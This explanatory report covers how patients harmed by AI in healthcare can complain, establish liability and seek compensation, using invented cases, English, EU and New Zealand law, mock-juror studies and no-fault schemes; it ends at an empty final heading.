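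Under Right 10, patients can complain in any form that suits them, to the person who treated them, the organisation, an independent advocate or the Health and Disability Commissioner. The provider must acknowledge the complaint in writing within five working days, unless it has already satisfied the patient. Within another ten working days, it must decide whether the complaint is justified or, if it needs more time, how much. It must explain why if it needs more than 20 additional working days, and it must update the patient at least once a month.

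These limits are stricter than England's, apart from the time for acknowledgement. The provider must also give the patient all the information it holds that may be relevant, which is even more useful for AI complaints. That should include the AI output and the record of who approved it, if the provider kept them. In England, a patient would usually have to ask for these separately under data protection law.

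The Commissioner can investigate a complaint, call a mediation conference, or refer the complaint to an advocate, to another agency or back to the provider. The Commissioner can also investigate without a complaint, which matters when harmed patients don't know that AI was involved. After finding a breach of the Code, the Commissioner can recommend an apology, training or a change in practice, and can refer serious cases to the Director of Proceedings, an independent prosecutor who can take them to a tribunal.

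The Commissioner formally investigates only a small share of complaints and can't order compensation. A provider has a defence if it took reasonable actions in the circumstances, but it is unclear how this defence applies to AI. For example, a small clinic might argue that it reasonably relied on a tool its national health service had approved. An overseas supplier that never deals with patients may not count as a provider.

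Published decisions on patients' complaints about AI systems are hard to find, in New Zealand or elsewhere. In 2017, the UK Information Commissioner's Office found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a kidney-injury app. That case concerned the use of records, not a wrong output. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its accuracy claims for software that summarised hospital patients' records. The settlement concerned marketing and did not decide any patient's complaint. The lack of decisions doesn't show that AI rarely harms patients, because software errors may be recorded under complaint categories such as "waiting times" or "staff attitude".

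### Three complaints

#### A wrong note

Maya, an invented patient, tells her GP that she drinks four units of alcohol a week. The AI-written note lists forty, and the GP signs it. Maya sees the note on her phone and calls the practice, which corrects it that afternoon.

This is a good outcome for Maya, but the complaint doesn't reach the supplier. The 2009 regulations don't require the practice to log it, and the MHRA doesn't treat a tool that only transcribes and summarises as a medical device. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that NHS England has published a register of 19 suppliers of these tools, but the suppliers certified themselves. The practice should tell the supplier about the error and check whether the wrong note has already gone to anyone, such as a specialist or a life insurer.

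Maya can make a data protection complaint if the GP insists that she did say forty. The best evidence is the recording, but the practice or supplier may have deleted it to protect her privacy. Without it, the fairest solution may be to add her account to the record.

#### A missed cancer

Ben, whose lung cancer both the software and the radiologist missed, has more options. If an NHS hospital took his first scan, he can complain to it within a year of learning about the error and ask for a copy of the software's output under data protection law. The hospital can report the software to the MHRA. If Ben thinks the radiologist was reckless, he can also complain to the General Medical Council, though one missed finding may not show that a doctor is unfit to practise.

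Ben's complaint stalls because the hospital can explain what the radiologist did, but only the manufacturer may know why the software missed the cancer, and the manufacturer owes him no explanation. The MHRA could press the manufacturer for one but might not share it with Ben. The ombudsman might then suggest a legal claim, since Ben wants compensation for the ten months he lost.

Ben would do no better under Article 85 in an EU country, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices.

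#### Bad advice from a chatbot

Tom, who is also invented, takes a blood thinner. He asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and it replies that he can. A week later, he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. Many people could be in his position. According to Healthwatch, OpenAI estimates that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

Neither the NHS complaints process nor the ombudsman can deal with Tom's complaint, because no health service gave the advice, and there is no doctor to report. The MHRA can act if the chatbot is a medical device, but that depends largely on the purpose its maker states, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can say that it isn't for medical use. Data protection law would help Tom get a copy of the conversation, but it wouldn't make the company answer for a false statement about ibuprofen, because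 the statement isn't about him.

In the EU, a patient who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot could use the European Commission's complaints tool if the same company made the chatbot and its model. The tool is open to consumers, as Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains. But the patient would have to identify an infringement of the AI Act, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily one.

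New Zealand's law might offer more, because its definition of a provider includes anyone who claims to provide health services to the public. That could include a company that advertises a chatbot as a source of medical care, though probably not one that advertises a general assistant. The Commissioner would also struggle to enforce a finding against a company with no staff in the country.

### Would a single entry point help?

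With a single entry point, the patient would only have to describe the problem once, and staff would send the complaint to every organisation that could act on it. Parts of this already exist in England. A patient can complain about a hospital to the regional board that pays for its services, and the board must forward the complaint if the patient consents. If one NHS organisation sends a misdirected complaint to another, the law treats it as if the patient had complained to the second organisation directly.

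Forwarding would save time for people who can't tell what went wrong. If Ben wrote to three bodies in turn and each took a month to tell him to complain elsewhere, he would use up a quarter of his year. A shared form could also reveal patterns, because Maya's complaint and those of 59 patients at other practices would all reach someone who could see that they involved the same product.

The main objection to forwarding complaints is that it gives nobody new powers, so Tom's complaint would promptly reach five bodies that still couldn't help him. Each body might also assume that another is dealing with the case, and patients might receive several partial replies instead of one full one. Sorting the complaints would also take staff time. If 1,000 arrived each month and each took 20 minutes to sort, this would take about 333 hours a month, or the work of a little over two people, before any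 investigation began.

A web form that only forwards emails would therefore achieve little. A useful entry point would need supporting legal rules. The date it receives a complaint should count towards the time limits of all the bodies involved. One body should take the lead and owe the patient a single answer, while safety regulators receive copies. Staff should ask for consent before sharing health records, and send the MHRA only what it needs to identify the product and the fault. Manufacturers should have to preserve the relevant logs and answer the lead body's questions. For complaints like Tom's, the law would have to name a body with power over consumer health chatbots.

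Hospitals can act before any of this happens. When Ben complains, the hospital can save the logs that day, treat his letter as a data protection complaint too, report the software to the MHRA, and send his questions to the manufacturer. Its next contract can require the manufacturer to cooperate with complaints and reply to such questions. These steps would give most NHS patients much of the benefit of a single entry point. They would not help Tom, who has no hospital to complain to, so a national service should start with people in his position.

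## How is responsibility for an AI-related injury established?

Ben's complaint about his missed lung cancer stalled because the hospital could explain only what the radiologist did. If he sues, a court will ask whether anyone failed to take reasonable care, whether the software was defective, and whether the lack of care or the defect caused his injury. The answers depend on what happened the day the radiologist read his scan.

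### Reconstructing what happened

*After harm involving AI*, a letter to a medical journal by Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), builds on an argument by the safety researcher Carl Macrae. Macrae holds that nobody can explain an AI-related injury by examining the technology alone, because software and health professionals make decisions together. Investigators also need evidence about the patient's care, the staff's experience, the hospital's management and the product's regulation. *From model failure to system harm* points out that a technically correct output can still cause harm, for example if it sends a clinic more patients than it can see.

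Johnston and colleagues suggest gathering this evidence with the revised London Protocol, a method for analysing safety incidents that treats one patient's care as a "window on the system". According to *From Blame to Learning*, the protocol sorts contributing factors into eight levels: the patient, individual staff, the task, the team, the work environment, information systems and technology, the organisation, and the wider institutional context. Investigators involve the patient and family, and keep the analysis separate from any disciplinary procedure.

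In Ben's case, investigators might find that the radiologist saw the software's "nothing suspicious" result before opening the image, had 60 scans to read that afternoon, and had never learned that the tool often misses small growths. A disciplinary inquiry would probably consider only the radiologist's mistake.

Johnston and colleagues argue that investigators need only enough evidence to explain how the model's output entered the decision. They don't need to trace every computation inside the model, just as they don't need complete access to a clinician's thoughts. That is a sensible standard for the hospital, but the manufacturer has to investigate further to correct the model. The letter proposes the method without testing it on real incidents.

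The method works only if the evidence still exists. The table lists the main records an investigator would want and compares them with NHS Resolution's guidance for the NHS in England.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What NHS Resolution advises |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Whether experts can repeat the analysis, and whether other patients face the same fault | Record which tool and version were in use at a given time |
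| Input | Whether the software received the right scan and complete information | No specific advice |
| Output as displayed | What the clinician saw, and when | Keep an audit trail that includes how staff considered outputs |
| Warnings and known limits | Whether the clinician had reason to doubt the output | Train staff on limitations and keep records of the training |
| The clinician's reasoning | Whether the clinician used their own judgement | Document any reasons for following or overriding the AI |
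| Time available | Whether a proper check was possible | No specific advice |

NHS Resolution also advises hospitals to keep their AI contracts and to document how they monitor "drift", a change in a model's performance over time. For a tool that patients use themselves, the records should include the literature the tool refers patients to.

The lack of advice about time could hurt clinicians. If the log shows that the radiologist had two minutes for each scan, Ben's lawyers can base the claim on the hospital's staffing. Without that record, a court may judge the radiologist as if they had time to read the scan carefully.

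Writing down a reason for every accepted output would take a lot of time, about 167 hours a year for 20,000 scans at 30 seconds each. Software could instead automatically record whether the radiologist opened the image before or after seeing the AI result, and staff could write reasons only for overrides and difficult cases.

### Duty, breach, causation and loss

A good reconstruction of events may identify several things that contributed to an injury without settling who is liable for it. In English law, a patient who claims negligence must prove on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not) that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss.

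Few AI cases have reached the English courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a Legal Statement on how existing law applies to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, and mainly concludes that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with most AI harms. The Statement doesn't bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects it to be persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

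Duty is the easiest step to establish in a claim against a hospital. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, which it can't pass on to a supplier. A trust that uses a defective diagnostic tool is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming its manufacturer. The trust is also vicariously liable for employees who use AI negligently, but not for the AI itself, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a wrong.

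Whether a developer owes patients a duty depends more on the facts. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the company behind a scan reader may owe them a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. If the manufacturer in Ben's case had test results showing that radiologists rarely notice the growths its software misses, those results would be strong evidence that it owed him a duty.

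The developer of a general-purpose model is usually further from the patient, and Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that it is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. This might not protect the maker of the chatbot that told Tom he could take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, since companies know people ask chatbots about their health. A court could still reduce Tom's damages for contributory negligence if he knew the combination was dangerous and took it anyway.

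The last step, loss, covers the injury and its consequences, such as extra care and missed earnings. AI changes little about this step. The difficult questions are about breach and causation.

### When is it careless to follow AI, or to ignore it?

In English law, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper, a test set by the 1957 case *Bolam*. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend an illogical practice by showing that it is common. Under the Legal Statement, what counts as reasonable care also depends on the profession, the task and the situation.

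#### Following wrong advice

Ben's radiologist accepted a wrong result from an AI tool. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that relying on a tool is normally reasonable if a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended it and the clinician uses it as intended. This defence is weaker if nobody has tested the tool on similar patients, or if other evidence contradicts the output. For example, a radiologist shouldn't accept "no tumour" without further checks if the patient is coughing up blood and has lost 10 kilograms.

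NHS Resolution tells clinicians to check AI results before making a decision, as with any other test. But a radiologist can check a scan carefully and still miss a faint growth. Clyde & Co expect a defendant in this position to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, and that the claim should therefore fail because there was no breach of duty.

The hospital's own duty might help Ben. Mishcon de Reya report that, under the final Statement, a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI's use. This is hard to reconcile with the defence that Clyde & Co describe. Both could be right if the hospital is liable for a supplier's carelessness, but not for an error that every party took reasonable care to avoid. No court has settled this yet, and many claims like Ben's could depend on it.

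#### Overriding right advice

Suppose instead that the software flagged Ben's growth and the radiologist dismissed it. Berz thinks the radiologist had a duty to follow the flag only if the tool was lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the radiologist could understand in clinical terms why it had flagged the scan. If all these conditions are met, the radiologist needs a good explanation for rejecting the output.

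Hindsight can make a doctor's reasonable decision to override an AI look careless. Berz gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. Among 1,000 women, the test correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 89. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, a doctor who dismisses a flag will be right about ten times out of eleven. But the women whose flags were false have no reason to sue, so a court sees only the overrides that went wrong. Even so, a one-in-eleven chance of cancer justifies another test, so dismissing the flag is still not acceptable.

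Fear of a claim can also push doctors to follow an AI tool against their own judgment. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary care, but a specialist who overrides it has to document the decision and justify not doing a biopsy. The biopsy is easier to defend in court, even if it isn't better for the patient.

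#### Not using a tool

A doctor can also be negligent for not using AI. The Legal Statement gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours. If there is no logical reason for that choice, a court can find a breach under *Bolitho* even if many radiologists do the same. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* warns that clinicians may face criticism whether or not they use AI.

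Berz argues that a tool's better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to use it. A model that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform a particular radiologist, and it may do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. For a duty to arise, Berz would require regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE and enough information for doctors to judge the tool's limits. A doctor would then be expected to use the tool unless, for example, it was unavailable, the patient refused or the case fell outside its intended use.

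This would protect clinicians from having to adopt every product with an impressive test result, but official endorsement takes time. If NICE took two years to assess a tool with good trial evidence, patients injured during that time would find it harder to argue that the hospital should have used it.

### Would the patient have been injured anyway?

Even a serious breach leads to no compensation if it didn't cause the injury. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the breach. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and cut his estimated chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance, because he probably wouldn't have been cured even without the delay.

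The rule would produce odd results for Ben. If the ten-month delay cut his chance of a cure from 70% to 45%, he could show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him. If his chance fell from 45% to 20%, he would have lost the same 25 percentage points but could not claim for the lost cure. He might still claim for any harsher treatment he needed as a result of the delay.

AI adds another uncertain step. Suppose the hospital's breach was failing to use a tool that detects 70% of growths like Ben's, and that radiologists act on 70% of its correct flags. Using the tool would then have had a 49% chance of leading to a diagnosis, just below the threshold. If the court assumes that a careful radiologist would have acted on the flag, the chance rises to 70%, which meets the threshold.

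Experts can sometimes fill a gap in the evidence by running the same version of the software on Ben's scan and on similar ones, if someone has kept that version. If the system can give different answers to the same input, they would need to run it many times.

When several parties were at fault, the patient may not have to show that any one breach was decisive. According to Mandagere, the Legal Statement accepts that a party can be liable for AI harm if its negligence "materially contributed" to the damage. For example, a manufacturer might conceal a weakness in the tool while the hospital gives radiologists too little time to compensate for it. This approach applies only where the damage would not have occurred without the combined failures.

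The Statement also suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to apply a test more generous to claimants, similar to the one in *Fairchild* (2002). In that case, the court held that it was enough for the defendant to have materially increased the risk of injury, because science could not show which exposure had caused it. Berz is more cautious and notes that the Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. Someone deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit should assume that the ordinary test will apply.

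#### When the records are missing

A hospital shouldn't benefit from failing to keep evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements it was required to take. The Court of Appeal said that when a defendant's breach of duty has made proof difficult, judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Legal Statement would allow the same approach if a developer should have recorded a system's inputs but did not.

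However, missing evidence alone isn't enough. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge drew no such conclusion from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. A patient therefore needs to show that the hospital or developer should have kept the AI record. NHS Resolution's guidance could help, although it isn't legislation. In the EU, the AI Act's duty to keep logs will help once it applies, but a hospital that deletes logs after the six-month minimum may argue that it broke no rule.

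Another doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court infer negligence from an accident that wouldn't normally happen with proper care. Berz doubts that it will often help with AI, because even well-tested systems sometimes give wrong results and several organisations may share control of them.

### Can the patient sue the manufacturer?

Under product liability law, the patient has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. This would help Ben if his radiologist and hospital had acted reasonably. The main obstacle in the United Kingdom is that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates most modern software.

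Under that Act, a scanner with built-in AI is probably a product, while software that a hospital buys separately probably isn't. Ben's rights against the manufacturer could therefore depend on how the hospital bought the tool, which he couldn't have known and which made no difference to his injury. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues identify two further problems in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). Courts assess the product as it was when the producer supplied it, so later updates and learning don't count. The producer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

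The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review whether the Act should cover software. In July, Clyde & Co said it expected a public consultation later in 2026 and warned that any change could take some time.

#### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes much further. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products generally stay under the previous rules, so a patient injured in 2027 by a tool that a hospital installed in 2025 may not benefit.

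| Question | UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | EU Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover separate software? | Probably not | Yes, including AI |
| Do later updates count? | Generally not | Yes, if the manufacturer controls them |
| Can a court presume a defect or causation? | No special presumption | Yes, in certain situations |
| Can the manufacturer argue that nobody could have known of the defect? | Yes | Yes, but countries may limit this defence |

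Chambers and Partners' *Defective by design* describes the right to obtain evidence as the most significant change. If patients present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. If the patient has established a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

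Under a further rule, if a product's technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity.

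Suppose Ben had his scan in France with software that reached the market in 2027. One missed growth wouldn't prove a defect because, according to its instructions, the software misses three in ten small growths. But if the manufacturer discloses the software and an expert finds that it misses 100 of 200 such growths, instead of the expected 60, Ben has good evidence of a defect. If it misses exactly 60, he would have to argue that software with this miss rate is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

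The directive doesn't cover a hospital that used a non-defective product badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts presume some of what a claimant has to prove, but later withdrew it. Claims against hospitals therefore depend on each country's law. The withdrawal may make little difference to patients like Ben, because the Commission assumed in its proposal that an ordinary negligence claim was adequate when a clinician had acted on AI advice. Berz disputes that assumption, since clinicians often can't question how a model reached its result.

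American patients face other obstacles when they sue a manufacturer. According to Stanford HAI's *Understanding liability risk*, courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object. Federal law blocks some injury claims over devices that the FDA has cleared. In most states, the patient also has to show that a reasonable, safer design was possible, which is difficult without access to the model. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that there is little case law on how to divide liability among developers, hospitals and clinicians.

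### Does human oversight make clinicians take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

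Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument about doctors, whom they call "liability sinks". The manufacturer chooses the training data and the hospital chooses the tool, but the clinician makes the final decision and is the easiest to sue. A claim against a doctor needs less technical evidence than one against a software company, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. NHS Resolution likewise expects most claims to be against the treating organisation. *Accidental injustice* concludes that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be held solely negligent for harm from software defects.

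It is unfair to blame a person for an AI system's error if they had too little time to prevent it. Lawton and colleagues report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, which is too late for a person to take over safely. A nurse with 29 seconds per referral has more time, but not enough to read the letter.

In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society asked ministers to bring AI tools under the Consumer Protection Act. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) describes two of the society's examples, a missed lung tumour and a recommendation for too high a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The society has an interest in moving liability away from the doctors it represents, but patients would also benefit from another party to claim against.

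An NHS hospital doctor is unlikely to pay Ben's damages personally, because NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence in NHS care, even when an employee uses an AI tool that the hospital hasn't approved. The schemes don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. When the hospital's liability depends on the doctor's negligence, somebody still has to prove that the doctor was at fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

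#### One defendant for the patient

The best reply to this criticism is that an injured patient needs one organisation that must answer the claim. Ben might never get compensation if he had to work out how much of his injury came from the training data, the software update, the hospital's settings and the radiologist's haste. He would be worse off under a rule that let each party blame the others than under one that sometimes held the wrong party responsible.

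The patient's single defendant could instead be the hospital, which is a better choice than a clinician because it chose the tool, set the workload and holds most of the records. A claim based on the hospital's own duty, as described in the Legal Statement, could compensate Ben without a finding against the radiologist. The hospital could then recover some of the money from the manufacturer under their contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Lawton and colleagues warn that recovery is difficult because the hospital has to show that the manufacturer is also liable, and the contract may exclude such claims. NHS Resolution tells hospitals to agree a clear route of recovery and to require manufacturers to have adequate indemnity cover.

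These contracts also affect safety. Suppose a fault in one product leads to a £250,000 claim at each of eight hospitals, and correcting it would cost the manufacturer £300,000. No single hospital loses enough to justify paying for the correction, although together they lose £2 million. If the contracts protect the manufacturer from all eight claims, it has little financial reason to correct the fault either, apart from the risk of losing customers. If the hospitals can recover their losses from the manufacturer, correcting the fault would cost it less than covering those losses.

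Lawton and colleagues propose another option, in which tools inform a discussion between doctor and patient instead of giving a recommendation to accept or reject. For someone with diabetes, the tool could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment. The doctor would still be liable for a careless decision, but would have had a real part in making it. This approach suits choosing between treatments better than reading a queue of scans, where the radiologist mainly needs to know whether there is a tumour.

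### What mock jurors decide

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with AI can be legally risky. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI software, says that 72.9% found against the radiologist in that situation.

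Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants blamed the radiologist less when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong also reduced the blame. A hospital that keeps good records of the AI's error rates could therefore help a radiologist explain why a flag deserved less weight than it seems to in hindsight.

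A follow-up study with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected mock jurors' judgments. The radiologist missed the same abnormality in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

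A second review may impress a jury even if it finds no more disease. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI allowed radiologists to do far less reading, and the results were no worse. If hospitals required two reviews mainly to protect themselves in court, they could lose much of the time that AI saves.

Treatment decisions produce a different pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

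In the study's scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient's condition worsens. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings.

| Doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
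|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects non-standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it as similarly reasonable. This is evidence against the worry that liability will stop doctors from following unusual but useful AI advice. However, every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to regard even the least popular decision as reasonable.

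Participants in these experiments read short descriptions online, without hearing opposing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. In the chemotherapy scenario, they also read that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove. The results apply even less directly to England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

They still matter for oversight, because clinicians may act on what they expect a court to think. If rejecting the AI's advice seems legally riskier than following it, the fear of being sued will strengthen automation bias. A hospital can reduce this pressure by telling staff that it will support well-reasoned overrides and by keeping the evidence needed to defend them.

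### How many claims involve AI?

Nobody has published a reliable count of claims for AI-related injury in England. A freedom of information request asked NHS Resolution how many claims in each year from 2014/15 to 2024/25 had technology, software or AI as a primary cause. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities* lists the request under the three causes in its title but gives no figures. None of these causes distinguishes a wrong AI output from a broken machine or a lost file.

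A low count of AI-related legal claims wouldn't show that AI rarely injures patients. Only about 2% of harmed people in the British survey made a legal claim, and some people who do claim won't know that AI was involved.

NHS Resolution asks hospitals to report potential AI claims early because it has little experience of them. These reports could produce a useful count if hospitals named the product and version in each one.

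## How can redress for algorithmic harm be designed?

An AI error can injure a patient even when nobody was careless and the software worked as well as its maker promised. That patient may get no compensation under the ordinary rules on fault and defects. Few governments have planned for this. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, notes that the World Health Organization's recommendations on regulating health AI don't include redress mechanisms for patients. Compensation schemes for medical injuries of any kind are also uncommon. Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England*, cite a survey of 27 countries which found that three-quarters had no such scheme.

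### Where claimants fail

Grace, an invented patient with dark skin, shows her GP a dark patch on the sole of her foot. The GP photographs it, and a tool bought by the local hospital rates it low-risk. The GP relies on that rating. Ten months later, a surgeon removes a melanoma that has spread to a lymph node.

The tool has assessed 40,000 patients in two years, 4,000 of them with dark skin. According to its instructions, it misses 10% of skin cancers, which is true for patients with lighter skin. Among patients with dark skin, it missed 12 of 40 cancers (30%). Five of those 12 patients, including Grace, now know that they have cancer, but the other seven think they are healthy.

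*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the search for redress into four steps, and Grace could fail at any of them. She first has to realise that software rated her photograph and that the rating was wrong. Even then, she knows of only one missed cancer, her own. The paper gives the example of a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected more than 200 older applicants. Each rejection looked isolated until someone compared them.

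Next, Grace has to choose where to take her case. Pi and Proctor support an AI ombudsman, which could be a new body or an existing ombudsman with its own AI experts. An existing one would suit Grace better, because the number of places to complain already confuses patients and a new body would add one more.

The third step is gathering evidence. Grace needs the tool's results broken down by skin tone, which the manufacturer may treat as confidential. Pi and Proctor describe teachers in Houston who couldn't check the software that rated their work because its developer called the algorithm a trade secret. Several organisations also contributed to Grace's injury, and each can blame another.

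Finally, Grace receives a decision and has to judge whether to accept it. If the hospital offers £15,000 while she is having cancer treatment, she may take it without knowing what her claim is worth.

A redress scheme can help patients through these steps or remove some of them. If the hospital has to tell Grace about the error and an official has to collect the evidence, she needs much less knowledge and stamina.

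### Six design choices

The table compares a negligence claim in England with two no-fault schemes, which pay for an injury without proof that anyone was negligent.

| Choice | Negligence claim in England | New Zealand | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | Patients injured by treatment from a registered health professional, or at their direction | Patients injured in health care in Sweden |
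| What must they show? | A breach of duty that caused a loss | A clear causal link to treatment, and an injury that is not an ordinary consequence of it | That the injury probably had one of the causes listed in law |
| What do they get? | Mainly money | Treatment, rehabilitation and compensation | Money, calculated largely as in a court claim |
| Who pays? | The NHS or the manufacturer | Earners, through a levy, and taxpayers | Care providers' insurance |
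| Who decides? | A judge, unless the parties settle | A public corporation, with a right of appeal | The insurer, with a claims panel and the courts as further steps |
| How do findings change care? | No automatic link | The corporation publishes injury trends | The main insurer runs safety projects with its owners, the regions |

These choices affect each other. A scheme that requires little proof will attract more claims, so whoever funds it will want to limit the size of payments or the kinds of injury covered.

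### How no-fault schemes work

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers injuries of all kinds, and people with cover can't sue for damages. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021), the scheme began in 1974, but from 1992 patients had to show "medical error". Since July 2005, they have needed to show only a treatment injury. ACC's claims handlers gather the evidence, and the patient receives a written decision.

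ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2025) gives the results of the 2005 rules. In their first year, ACC accepted 2,047 of 3,601 claims (57%). In 2024/25, it accepted 17,768 of 23,838 (75%). It paid NZ$412 million on treatment injuries that year, nearly two-thirds of it for treatment and rehabilitation. Since 2015/16, the number of accepted claims had doubled and payments had more than tripled. Payments grew faster partly because a serious injury adds costs every year for decades.

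Sweden's *Patient Injuries Act (1996:799)* (1996) instead requires every care provider to have patient insurance. Patients can claim from the insurer or sue for damages. The largest insurer, Löf, covers care funded by the country's 21 regions. Löf (2026) reports that in 2025 it received 22,800 claims, compensated patients in just over 40% of the cases it decided, and paid out nearly SEK 740 million. The average payment for an orthopaedic injury was about SEK 39,000, so many of the sums were modest.

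Holm and colleagues say that no-fault schemes are meant to be faster than litigation. That is plausible, since nobody has to prove negligence, but neither ACC's figures nor Löf's include how long patients wait for a decision.

The main objection to a no-fault scheme is its cost. England paid £2.8 billion for clinical negligence in 2023/24, according to Assame and colleagues, and a no-fault scheme would save some of the legal fees. But only about 2% of harmed people in the British survey had made a legal claim, and more might claim under a no-fault scheme. If five times as many people claimed and the average payment fell by two-thirds, the total would still rise by two-thirds. The Swedish and New Zealand figures can't show whether the total would rise, because the schemes pay for different things. ACC's *Annual report 2025* (2025) records a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion, but that figure also includes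 sports injuries, road crashes and every other accident.

### Would an AI error qualify?

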